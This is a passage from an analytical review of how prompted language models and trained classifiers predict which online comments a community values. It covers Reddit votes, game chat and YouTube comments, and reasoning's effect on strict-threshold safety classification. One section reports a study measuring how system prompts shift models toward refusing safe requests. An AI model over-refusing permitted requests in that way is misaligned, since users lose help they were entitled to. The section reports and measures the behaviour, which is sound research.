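A lack of information would normally lower a model's sensitivity without making it reject more comments than it accepts. But it can lead to rejection if the prompt suggests that valued comments are rare. A judge who believes this needs strong evidence to accept a comment, and seldom has it without knowing the community. In the table above, reducing d′ from 0.91 to 0.57 lowers the share of valued comments accepted from 68% to 61% when the judge believes that half of the comments are valued, and from 14% to 1.6% when the judge believes that 20% are.

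Researchers could test this combination with four versions of the prompt, which include or omit the community description and parent comment and state a share of either 5% or 50%. If the two causes reinforce each other, the added information should change d′ by about the same amount at both shares but lower the criterion much more at 5%. Giving the model the description of the wrong subreddit would show whether it uses the description at all. Researchers could also ask regular members of each subreddit to predict the votes from the comment alone. If they did no better than GPT-4o, much of the information the model lacked would be missing from the text of the comments.

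## What do reasoning prompts, examples and context change?

On VASTU, rewording the prompt mostly changed how often a model classified comments as valued. Prompts that asked for reasoning or listed human values led models to accept more of the valued comments, but also more of the others. Information about the conversation and the community was more helpful to GPT-4o in distinguishing the two, though GPT-4o still did worse than the trained encoders. Studies of other tasks suggest that reasoning can raise a model's accuracy and still make it worse at picking out the few items that most clearly belong to a class.

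### VASTU's four prompts

Goyal and colleagues gave each of three OpenAI models four prompts:

- The direct prompt asks whether the comment would reach the top 5% of upvotes and allows only HIGH or LOW as an answer.
- The reasoning prompt breaks the question into steps. The model should consider what the community values, then what the community might like or dislike about the comment, and then decide.
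- The examples prompt first shows three labelled comments from the same community. Two are HIGH and one is LOW, or the reverse, and the mix alternates from one test comment to the next.
- The values prompt lists the ten basic human values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as achievement, security and benevolence. The model considers which of them the comment expresses, which the community cares about, and whether they match.

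The table gives the published AUROC and F1 scores. Its other columns are estimates from the same formulas used earlier for the direct prompt.

| Model | Prompt | AUROC | F1 | Valued comments accepted | Non-valued comments accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 0.58 | 0.41 | 29% | 13% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 0.56 | 0.40 | 29% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.74 |
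| GPT-4o | Examples | 0.60 | 0.42 | 29% | 9% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Values | 0.60 | 0.48 | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 0.56 | 0.38 | 27% | 15% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.39 | 29% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Examples | 0.56 | 0.40 | 29% | 17% | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Values | 0.55 | 0.45 | 37% | 27% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | Direct | 0.53 | 0.20 | 12% | 6% | 0.39 | 1.38 |
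| GPT-5-mini | Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.37 | 26% | 16% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | Examples | 0.53 | 0.22 | 13% | 7% | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | Values | 0.57 | 0.38 | 26% | 12% | 0.53 | 0.90 |

### More acceptances, but little better judgement

The reasoning prompt raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 0.20 to 0.37. On a test with 500 valued and 500 non-valued comments, the model would accept about 73 more valued comments and 53 more non-valued ones. Its criterion fell from 1.38 to 0.80 while its d′ barely changed, so most of the gain in F1 came from a lower threshold.

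The values prompt had a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini. On the same 1,000 comments, the model would accept about 49 more valued comments and 59 more non-valued ones. Its F1 rose by 0.07, but its precision fell from 64% to 58% and its accuracy from 56% to 55%. Its acceptance rate rose from 21% to 32%, and the same rise would have added 0.09 to the F1 of a classifier that accepted comments at random.

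Goyal and colleagues also conclude that the values prompt changes the decision threshold more than the ability to rank comments. But they describe the higher F1 scores as a better trade-off between precision and recall, which overstates the improvement for GPT-4o-mini. The evidence of a real improvement is stronger for GPT-4o, whose AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.60. Even that gain is doubtful, because another table lists GPT-4o's AUROC with the direct prompt as 0.60.

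Nobody has tested why the values prompt makes models more generous. Most comments may express at least one of ten admirable values, so a model that looks for them would usually find a good point. Researchers could check this with a prompt that lists ten common faults. If that prompt made the models stricter by a similar amount, Schwartz's theory would probably matter less than the request to look for good points.

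### Did the prompts cut false negatives by 30 points?

Goyal and colleagues report that the reasoning and values prompts reduced false negatives "by nearly 30 percentage points", but their published scores don't support a fall that large for any one model. The estimated false-negative rate falls by about 15 points for GPT-5-mini with either prompt. With the values prompt, it falls by about 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8 for GPT-4o.

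These estimates depend on the AUROC scores, but F1 alone also limits how far the false negative rate could have fallen. If a model does at least as well as chance on a balanced test, its recall must lie between F1/(2 − F1) and F1/(2 − 2 × F1). For GPT-5-mini, recall was therefore at least 11% with the direct prompt and at most 31% with the values prompt, so the false negative rate could have fallen by at most just under 20 points. The limit for the other two models is also about 20 points or less.

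If the reasoning prompt had raised GPT-5-mini's recall by 30 points, from 12% to 42%, at an AUROC of 0.55, F1 would also have been higher, at about 0.48 instead of 0.37.

The larger figure may come from comparing different models. GPT-5-mini rejected about 88% of the valued comments with the direct prompt, and GPT-4o rejected about 63% with the values prompt, a difference of 25 points. Goyal and colleagues made the claim about a plot of the best models in each family, so they could plausibly have compared models this way. But an operator who keeps the same model and adds Schwartz's values to the prompt should expect a much smaller change.

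### Examples and context

The three labelled examples made little difference. GPT-4o gained 0.02 in AUROC, and the other two models gained nothing. The examples gave GPT-4o some information about local taste, which, by the estimates above, helped it reject more non-valued comments but did not lead it to accept more valued ones.

Three comments can show little of what a community likes. One might be a joke that did well and another a joke that failed, with no explanation of the difference. In Laubrock's tests on AI-written text, sixteen examples often helped but two hardly did, so VASTU's result doesn't rule out that more examples would help. Since half of the examples were HIGH on average, they could also have corrected the impression that valued comments are rare. But the prompt still referred to the top 5%, and all three models remained conservative.

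Goyal and colleagues tested context separately, in three conditions ranging from the comment alone to the comment with its parent comment and a description of the community. The fullest context raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62, though fine-tuned small language models gained more.

GPT-4o seems to have improved mainly by accepting fewer non-valued comments. If it still accepted 29% of the valued comments, an AUROC of 0.62 would mean that it accepted only about 5% of the non-valued ones, down from 13%. Its d′ would then have risen from 0.57 to about 1.1, but its F1 only from 0.41 to 0.43. The values prompt raised F1 by 0.07 with almost no change in d′. An operator who chose between the two by F1 would therefore pick the values prompt, even though it did less to improve the model's ability to distinguish valued comments from the rest.

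Including the parent comment could reduce false positives, because some replies look good only in isolation. For example, a clear, polite explanation is less impressive when the parent comment already said the same thing. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but if GPT-4o's correct starting AUROC is 0.60, context raised it by only 0.02.

### Asking for reasoning and training a model to reason

Goyal and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not help models predict a community's approval, but neither of the two findings they cite is a good test of this. The first is that the reasoning prompt did not improve GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. The second, which concerns training rather than prompting, is that GPT-5-mini, a model trained to reason, did worst.

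The reasoning prompt's template put the prediction before the reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produce no hidden reasoning before they answer, so their written reasoning probably came too late to improve the prediction.

GPT-5-mini, by contrast, reasons before it writes its answer under every prompt, including the direct one, so the steps in the reasoning prompt could influence its decision. This may be why that prompt changed GPT-5-mini's answers more than those of the other two models. But comparing GPT-5-mini with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of training a model to reason, because the two differ in many other ways. A fairer test would compare one model with its reasoning on and off.

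*GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation with changing rules, tested GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1 with their optional thinking mode on and off. Thinking worsened nearly all the main scores on one of the benchmark's two tasks and gave small, inconsistent gains on the other. The researchers suggest that long reasoning leads a model away from the literal rules, but they did not test this.

Prompts that ask for reasoning do somewhat better on ordinary text classification. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven ways of prompting on five datasets that included news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. Simple step-by-step prompts typically improved large models by 1% to 3%. More elaborate methods that explore several branches of reasoning often did no better than a direct prompt and sometimes did worse, especially with small models. Some methods used 10 to 100 times as much text to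 reach an answer. A properly ordered reasoning prompt might therefore help a little on VASTU, but these results give no reason to expect it to close the gap with trained classifiers.

### When accuracy rises but the strictest judgements get worse

Accuracy describes a classifier at one threshold. An operator who can tolerate very few false positives needs a much higher threshold, where reasoning can worsen performance. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two tasks with and without reasoning. One task was to detect unsafe prompts and responses. The other was to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that a source document did not support.

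The researchers scored each text by comparing the probabilities of the two possible labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". When reasoning was on, they made this comparison after the model had finished reasoning. They could then raise the threshold for flagging a text until the model flagged no more than 1% of the safe texts, and measure how many unsafe texts it still caught.

The clearest result came from Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning for safety classification. These are averages over nine datasets:

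| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Reasoning made the model right more often, but it cut recall at the strictest of these limits by almost two thirds. Chegini and colleagues attribute this drop to reasoning pushing the scores toward the extremes. Many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning, but most were below 0.1 or above 0.9 with it, including those for texts the model got wrong.

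Given 1,000 safe texts, the reasoning version of such a model would flag about 153 at its default threshold. A 1% limit allows only 10 false positives, so the operator has to raise the threshold until the model no longer flags the other 143. If many of those 143 texts have scores close to 1, the model will also miss most of the unsafe texts at the new threshold.

The researchers also stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and measured the probability of each label. For one safe message, the probability of the "unsafe" label rose from 9% to 99%. The average for false positives also rose steadily, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text counts as a false positive only if its final score is high. Reasoning also corrected many mistakes. Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe examples. With reasoning, it labelled 705 of these correctly and wrongly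 flagged only 63 other safe examples.

At the 1% limit, reasoning lowered average recall in all 19 combinations of model and task, by 1 to 26 percentage points, but it did not lower recall on every dataset. On questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the recall of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the correct answers at its default threshold, so meeting the 1% limit required a much smaller adjustment.

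A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better results at a strict threshold either. Across the hallucination datasets, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921 but lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 51.8% to 39.2%. A similar drop could matter to an operator who wants to highlight a few comments from a long thread, because even a low false-positive rate can let in more non-valued comments than valued ones. VASTU can't show whether this drop occurs with community votes, because the prompted models returned only HIGH or LOW.

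### Label probabilities, stated confidence and combined scores

An operator could also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared this stated confidence with label probabilities, using QwQ-32B on the nine safety datasets. The table shows average recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
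| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved stated confidence scores, but they still performed worse than label probabilities. Without reasoning, stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine datasets. Stated confidence and label probabilities mostly ranked texts in a similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8, so the failure is probably due to stated confidence taking too few distinct values. If a model gives 3% of the safe texts its highest confidence rating for being unsafe, no threshold can flag only some of those texts. To keep the false positive rate under 1%, the operator has to leave them all unflagged, along with every unsafe text that received the same rating.

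The researchers found that averaging a model's scores from runs with and without reasoning partly solved the problem. For QwQ-32B on the COVID-19 questions, the average reached a recall of 79.2% at the 1% limit, better than either method alone. Averaging was less successful elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-32B on the safety datasets, recall was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% with the average, although the average had the best accuracy. Averaging also requires two runs for every text.

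Another remedy was to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one dataset of messages to chatbots, this raised the recall of QwQ-32B with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. The researchers reset the threshold to the same false-positive rate each time, so the gain must have come from better ranking of the messages with the highest scores, not from a stricter or looser criterion. Even so, the models generally did better at this limit without reasoning.

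### Does written reasoning lose information?

Studies of search engines offer a possible explanation for the extreme scores. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) suggested that once a model concludes in its reasoning that a passage is relevant, it gives that passage a very high score, even if another passage is more relevant.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, trained Qwen3-8B to label a passage as relevant or not, write an explanation, and then give the label again. They ranked passages by the model's probabilities at each label and scored the order of the top ten results out of 100. On a standard set of web searches, the ranking from the first label scored 72.7 and the ranking from the second scored 68.2. On a set of harder questions, the scores were 22.0 and 19.5. The written labels were the same in both places, so the explanation had made the underlying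 probabilities less useful for ranking.

When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels, the reasoning models matched or beat the accuracy of direct models in eight of nine tests, but they still ranked passages slightly worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. A separate model that read the finished explanation and then scored the passage also did worse than direct scoring.

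Chen and colleagues propose that an explanation in words can't express all the fine distinctions in a model's internal state. This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that those distinctions must be lost, because a model can still read the original passage after writing the explanation. They leave open whether other designs or training methods would prevent the loss.

Training also seems to affect how extreme the scores become. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found that scores were less extreme in some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but not in others, such as gpt-oss. The study compared finished models, so it can't identify which part of their training was responsible. It also distinguishes extreme scores from ordinary overconfidence. Rescaling can correct scores that are all somewhat too high,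 but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both have practically the same score.

### How system prompts affect safety decisions

VASTU's prompts changed the criterion more than sensitivity, but the evidence comes from estimates for three models. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth measured both directly in a much larger experiment on a different judgement, whether to refuse a request. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message.

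The prompts covered eight types of instruction, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, or asking for clarification. Each type was written at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might tell the model to be "safety-first". An explicit one specified when to refuse, and the most detailed also included what to do in uncertain cases.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. After setting aside the variation in d′ and in the criterion that other factors explained, they measured what share of the rest each factor explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

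| What varied | Effect on d′ | Effect on the criterion |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| The type of instruction | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| The clarity of the instruction | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Every model refused more readily when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly. The average criterion was 0.30 with the first instruction and 0.55 with the second. At those criteria, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the first instruction, and about 74% and 4% with the second.

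Clearer instructions also made models refuse more in this experiment, with the average criterion falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the most detailed. But they hardly improved the models' ability to apply the distinction, with d′ at 2.36 and 2.41 respectively.

The choice of model mattered far more. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An operator who wants better judgement from a prompted classifier may gain more by trying another model than by rewriting the instructions. But none of these system prompts supplied new facts about the requests, so the experiment isn't evidence against adding context such as a parent comment.

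The scores for the most advanced models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are rough because each judged only 28 to 30 requests to limit cost, while the other ten models judged 850. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, instructions still affected the criterion more than they affected d′.

Their method of recognising refusals is a more serious weakness. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the responses into six kinds. A human rater checked 105 responses from the three advanced models and agreed with only 69% of the final labels. Many disagreements concerned responses that declined a request but offered a safe alternative, which the main analysis did not count as refusals. Some of the apparent changes in criterion could therefore reflect changes in how models declined rather than how often.

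## Does a written definition of valued content solve the problem?

Prompted models can be much more likely to label content as valued when they are given a written definition. In a study of chat in the Call of Duty shooting games, GPT-4o was given a definition of helpful chat and some labelled examples, and missed only about a fifth of the helpful chats. But the test favoured GPT-4o, and trained classifiers did better in two tests on YouTube comments. A definition also changes the task, because the chats that fit it may not be the ones that players would vote for.

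### GPT-4o on Call of Duty chat

*Prosocial Behavior Detection in Player Game Chat* (Kocielnik, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at Caltech and the games publisher Activision. They looked for "prosocial" chat, which benefits other players, so that a game could one day reward it. Single messages are often only two words long, so the researchers joined everything a player typed during a match into one text and classified that.

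Kocielnik and colleagues used two sets of these chats. The smaller set, of 960 chats, came from *Self-Anchored Attention Model for Sample-Efficient Classification of Prosocial Text Chat* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). Two people had labelled each chat, and 53% were prosocial. Kocielnik and colleagues used this set to choose a prompt and improve the definition. They then had GPT-4o label the larger set, of 10,000 new chats, trained six other classifiers on those labels, and compared all seven. The table shows four of the seven.

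| Classifier | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| SetFit | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

SetFit fine-tunes a sentence encoder on pairs of examples and then trains a simple classifier on the encoder's output. A support vector machine (SVM) is an older method that separates two classes with a boundary.

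GPT-4o missed 20% of the prosocial chats, compared with an estimated 71% of the valued comments on VASTU. It was also more precise than BERT, which made about twice as many false positives for each prosocial chat it found. If 27% of the test chats were prosocial, as in the full set of 10,000, GPT-4o's d′ was about 2.6, compared with 0.57 on VASTU, and its criterion was about 0.4, compared with 0.83. So it was less conservative on the game chats, but also far better at telling the two classes apart.

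### Labels, personas and examples

Kocielnik and colleagues tried 66 combinations of model and prompt on the smaller set. Adding a definition raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79. Using neutral label names such as LABEL-1 instead of PROSOCIAL raised AUROC more, from 0.72 to 0.81. The researchers suggest that the word "prosocial" brings in general associations that don't suit the game. Without guidance specific to the game, GPT-4o wrongly flagged phrases like "nice kill", which is a compliment between players.

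Some prompts told the model to act as a moderator, a community manager or a Call of Duty veteran. Prompts without a persona had an average AUROC of 0.80, and the moderator and community manager personas lowered it. Kocielnik and colleagues think the moderator persona may make the model focus on enforcing rules. That would fit Goyal and colleagues' remark that off-the-shelf models act like moderators, but a lower AUROC doesn't show that the model rejected more chats.

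Labelled examples helped too. For each new chat, the researchers searched 200 human-labelled chats for the most similar ones and added them to the prompt. AUROC levelled off at 0.83 with 8 to 16 examples per class. The best prompt gave GPT-4o 16 examples of each class, the definition, neutral labels and no persona. With it, GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.85 and a precision of 0.93. VASTU's prompts had at most three examples, which were not chosen for their similarity to the comment. The Call of Duty researchers had also fine-tuned the encoder that found similar chats, so their system was partly trained.

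The averages may exaggerate the effect of wording. The prompts with retrieved examples always included the definition, and the published ones also had neutral labels and no persona. If the averages include these prompts, some of the apparent benefit of these wording choices comes from the examples.

### Rewriting the definition

The original definition covered behaviour "intended" to benefit another player. Experts at Activision looked at chats where GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels and decided whether the label was wrong or the definition was unclear. They revised the definition five times.

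| Version | Main change | Disagreement between GPT-4o and human labels |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Original definition | 25.4% |
| 2 | Looks at benefit instead of intention, and lists examples such as sharing loot or thanking someone | 22.4% |
| 3 | Excludes only asking for help, or only pointing out behaviour that hurts the team | 19.3% |
| 4 | Excludes threats to abandon the team and toxicity towards it; includes help with equipment | 14.7% |
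| 5 | Clearer wording | 12.8% |
| 6 | Excludes nagging for help and excessive complaints | 9.7% |

The fourth version, which mostly added exclusions, brought the largest fall, even though the second replaced nearly all of the text. A model would need these exclusions because a player who keeps begging teammates for a revive uses much of the same vocabulary as a player who offers one.

The better definition probably doesn't explain the whole fall in disagreement. The experts also changed about 6% of the human labels while revising it, which could account for up to 6 of the nearly 16 percentage points. They measured disagreement on the same chats they had used to write the new rules, so it would probably be higher on new chats. The published counts also imply that the number of chats compared varied between about 790 and 960 across versions.

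The exclusions also favour precision. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote the definition this way because they aimed to reward players and considered false positives worse than missed prosocial chats. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) also favoured precision when identifying counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech, because counterspeech was rare in its data. Operators can therefore use a definition to make a model stricter, and if they dislike the result, they can see which rule to change.

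### Why the comparison favours GPT-4o

BERT and the other trained classifiers learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels, including the mistaken ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well BERT would have done with 10,000 human labels.

The reference labels favoured GPT-4o as well. Reviewers settled the cases where GPT-4o and another classifier disagreed, but apparently no one checked GPT-4o's label when every classifier agreed with it. Classifiers trained to imitate GPT-4o would share many of its mistakes, and the test would count those shared mistakes as correct answers. GPT-4o's true error rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones, though it's hard to say by how much.

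The test was also fairly small. The detailed recall figures are all multiples of 1/158, which suggests that the test contained about 158 prosocial chats. If so, GPT-4o found 127 of them and BERT about 125. GPT-4o also wrongly labeled about 19 other chats as prosocial, compared with about 40 for BERT.

The smaller set of chats allows a fairer comparison because its original labels came from people alone. Li and colleagues trained several classifiers on about 190 of the chats and tested them on the rest. BERT reached an AUROC of 0.75. Their own classifier, which is designed for small datasets and compares each new chat with all the labelled ones, reached 0.84. GPT-4o reached 0.85 with the best of 66 combinations. With this little data, prompting GPT-4o worked better than ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, but only about as well as training the specialised classifier.

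Li and colleagues also prompted two versions of a much smaller model, Mistral-7B, with a few labelled examples. Version 0.1 missed 17% of the prosocial chats and, judging by its precision, wrongly accepted about 60% of the others. Version 0.2 missed 45% and wrongly accepted about 25%. The type of error a prompted model tends to make on this task can change between releases, as it did for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on Reddit removals.

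### Sending only the uncertain chats to GPT-4o

GPT-4o took about two seconds per chat, and one week of play produced more than 3 million chats. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore let the SVM decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to GPT-4o. They preferred the SVM to BERT for this step because its predicted probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies.

The operator sets a midpoint and a tolerance. With a midpoint of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.1, for example, GPT-4o classifies every chat that the SVM gives a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 of being prosocial. The SVM would have accepted most of these, so GPT-4o mainly removes false positives. With a midpoint of 0.3, GPT-4o mostly receives chats that the SVM would have rejected. It accepts some of them, which raises recall, but it never receives the false positives that the SVM scored highly.

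| Midpoint | Chats sent to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (SVM alone) | 0% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| None (GPT-4o alone) | 100% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Kocielnik and colleagues emphasise a setting that sends about 35% of chats to GPT-4o, with a precision of about 0.90 and a cost reduction of about 70%. But sending 35% would save about 65%, and recall near that setting was only about 0.7. They also stress that the combined system was more precise than GPT-4o alone. If the test had 158 prosocial chats, the combined system at the 40% setting in the table missed 11 more of them than GPT-4o alone and made about 14 false positives instead of 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

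The saving in time and the operator's ability to trade precision for recall are much more certain. The system's effect on players' behaviour is unknown because Activision did not use its output in the game.

### Two tests on YouTube comments

*Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Candy Speech Detection* (Clausen, Scheffler and Wiegand, 2025) describes a competition to detect "candy speech", meaning comments that encourage, praise or support someone. People labelled 46,286 German YouTube comments using written guidelines. The test comments came from videos that were not in the training data.

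The winning entry, *AIxcellent Vibes at GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Candy Speech Detection* (Thelen, Blaneck and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned the encoder XLM-RoBERTa. *Quabynar at GermEval 2025 Candy Speech Detection* (Akomeah, Kruschwitz and colleagues, 2025) prompted Mistral-NeMo without examples. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of comments in each class.

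| Classifier | Candy speech missed | Other comments accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 14% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-NeMo, prompted | 20% | 23% | 1.6 | −0.1 |

The prompted model, Mistral-NeMo, showed no bias toward answering no, even though its instructions were to answer no if uncertain. The same model had missed 73% of the removed comments in Zhan and colleagues' Reddit test. Here its weakness was in telling candy speech from other comments. The fine-tuned model made fewer errors of both kinds, so changing Mistral-NeMo's threshold would not let it match the fine-tuned model. Another prompted model, Mistral-8x7B, did much worse on the training comments. It missed only 6% of the candy speech but, by the same calculation, accepted about three quarters of everything else.

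Mistral-NeMo's prompt defined candy speech as "positive, respectful, or encouraging language", while the annotators' guidelines distinguished ten types, including gratitude and membership of a fan group. Thelen and colleagues trained their encoder to mark the exact words that expressed each type, and counted a comment as candy speech if the encoder marked anything. In their tests, a German encoder trained this way reached an F1 of 0.903, compared with 0.887 when trained on yes-or-no labels. So part of the winner's lead may come from training on labels that applied the definition in more detail.

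A much newer model did not remove the gap on supportive comments. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.4 with definitions of positive, neutral and negative comments about gender. Positive comments were those that affirm or empower a gender group or promote equality. The 9,600 comments came from YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and three people from the relevant country labelled each one.

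| Model | F1, positive | F1, neutral | F1, negative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SetFit, trained on human labels | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompted | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 matched the trained classifier on negative comments but did clearly worse on positive ones. Across the models, the most common mistake with supportive comments was to label them negative. Koch and colleagues point out that a comment condemning violence against women shares much of its vocabulary with a hostile one. They suspect that training models to notice harm makes this mistake more common, but did not test it.

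The definitions also left people a lot to interpret. Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels was 0.83 in India but only 0.49 in Nigeria, where annotators disagreed over whether phrases like "man must hustle" were encouragement or a stereotype. SetFit also depended on local labels. When it was trained on two countries and tested on the third, its average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.67 to 0.47, well below GPT-5.4's 0.64. An operator who has a definition but no local labels may therefore do better with a strong prompted model than with a classifier trained on data from other countries.

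### Fitting a definition and winning votes

In all these tests, the right answer depends on whether a text fits a description. Koch and colleagues call this kind of labelling "prescriptive", because annotators apply shared rules instead of recording their personal reactions. Votes on Reddit are personal reactions, and voters don't have to agree on a reason.

The Call of Duty method depends on experts having the authority to decide which labels are correct. When GPT-4o and the human labels disagreed about players who nagged for help, Activision's experts could decide that nagging didn't count, write a rule, and correct any labels that broke it. An operator who wants to predict votes can't settle a disagreement that way, because the votes determine the labels. If a subreddit upvotes a rude joke, the joke is HIGH even if the definition excludes rude jokes. The operator can only try to describe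 the community's taste more accurately.

The two kinds of value can also conflict. Li and colleagues used an existing detector to rank the game chats from least to most toxic, and this ranking predicted the prosocial label with an AUROC of 0.73. The same approach scored 0.45 on VASTU. Some of the difference comes from the labels, since the annotators' instructions described "not-prosocial" chat as toxic. Goyal and colleagues found that prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in many subreddits, so even a perfect detector of such comments would predict votes poorly there.

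Even within a single audience, people may apply the same definition differently. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) studied hopeful and supportive comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, using raters with different political affiliations. Three raters gave three different labels to 11.3% of the comments. The researchers trained a separate model for each affiliation and another for the majority view. Their fine-tuned models did considerably better than prompted ones.

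A definition is the right target for an operator who wants to reward a particular kind of behaviour, such as helping teammates, and prompting a strong model is a reasonable way to start. It is still unclear how much a definition can help an operator who wants to find what the community likes, because people may not be able to write down all of that taste. Researchers could test this by asking a subreddit's moderators to write a definition from its highly upvoted comments, revising it as Activision's experts did, and then checking the model's predictions against votes on new comments. If the revised definition raised GPT-4o's best AUROC on VASTU from 0.62 to nearly ModernBERT's 0.74, that would mean the model had mostly lacked information that people can put into words.

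## What does training on a community's votes add that prompting does not?

Training on votes mostly makes a classifier better at ranking comments. Many trained classifiers also no longer reject most of what the community values, but VASTU's fine-tuned small language models apparently still rejected almost as much of it as GPT-4o did. Some of this improvement in ranking probably has little to do with the community's taste, because a trained model also learns other things that affect votes, such as the time of posting.

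### What written criteria leave out

An operator could describe a community's taste in a prompt instead of training on its votes. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such descriptions can capture. One of its 42 tasks was to predict which stories on the fiction forum r/WritingPrompts would get many upvotes. Several algorithms searched labelled stories for criteria that predicted success, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. A language model scored every story on each criterion, and another model learned from the votes how to combine the scores.

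This method reached an AUROC of 0.61 with eight criteria and 0.67 with 144, and the researchers estimate that more criteria would add almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned directly on the stories and votes, reached 0.79.

That gap of 0.12 overstates the fine-tuned model's advantage in judging quality, because the model had also learned signals only weakly related to a story's quality. Correcting for 70 of these lowered its AUROC by 0.05, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that it would level off at about 0.73 with more corrections. At that level, written criteria would capture about 73% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over chance, up from 57% before any correction. An ordinary prompt would probably capture less, because the votes also determined how much weight each criterion got.

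Some communities' preferences are easier to put into words than others. On r/Jokes, written criteria captured about 85% of the trained model's advantage. Across the tasks, votes and similar crowd signals were harder to describe than the choices of editors or prize juries. A detailed prompt may therefore work better for imitating an editor than for predicting what a forum will upvote.

### Does a classifier need the community's own votes?

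Goyal and colleagues trained two versions of each of VASTU's supervised classifiers, a "local" one on a single community's comments and a "pooled" one on comments from all 15 communities. ModernBERT's scores come from the later version of the study, and the encoder scores above it come from the first version.

| Classifier | Pooled AUROC | Local AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
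| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT, encoder frozen | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| BERT, last two layers trained | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| BERT, all layers trained | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| XLNet, all layers trained | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| ModernBERT, all layers trained | 0.73 | 0.74 |

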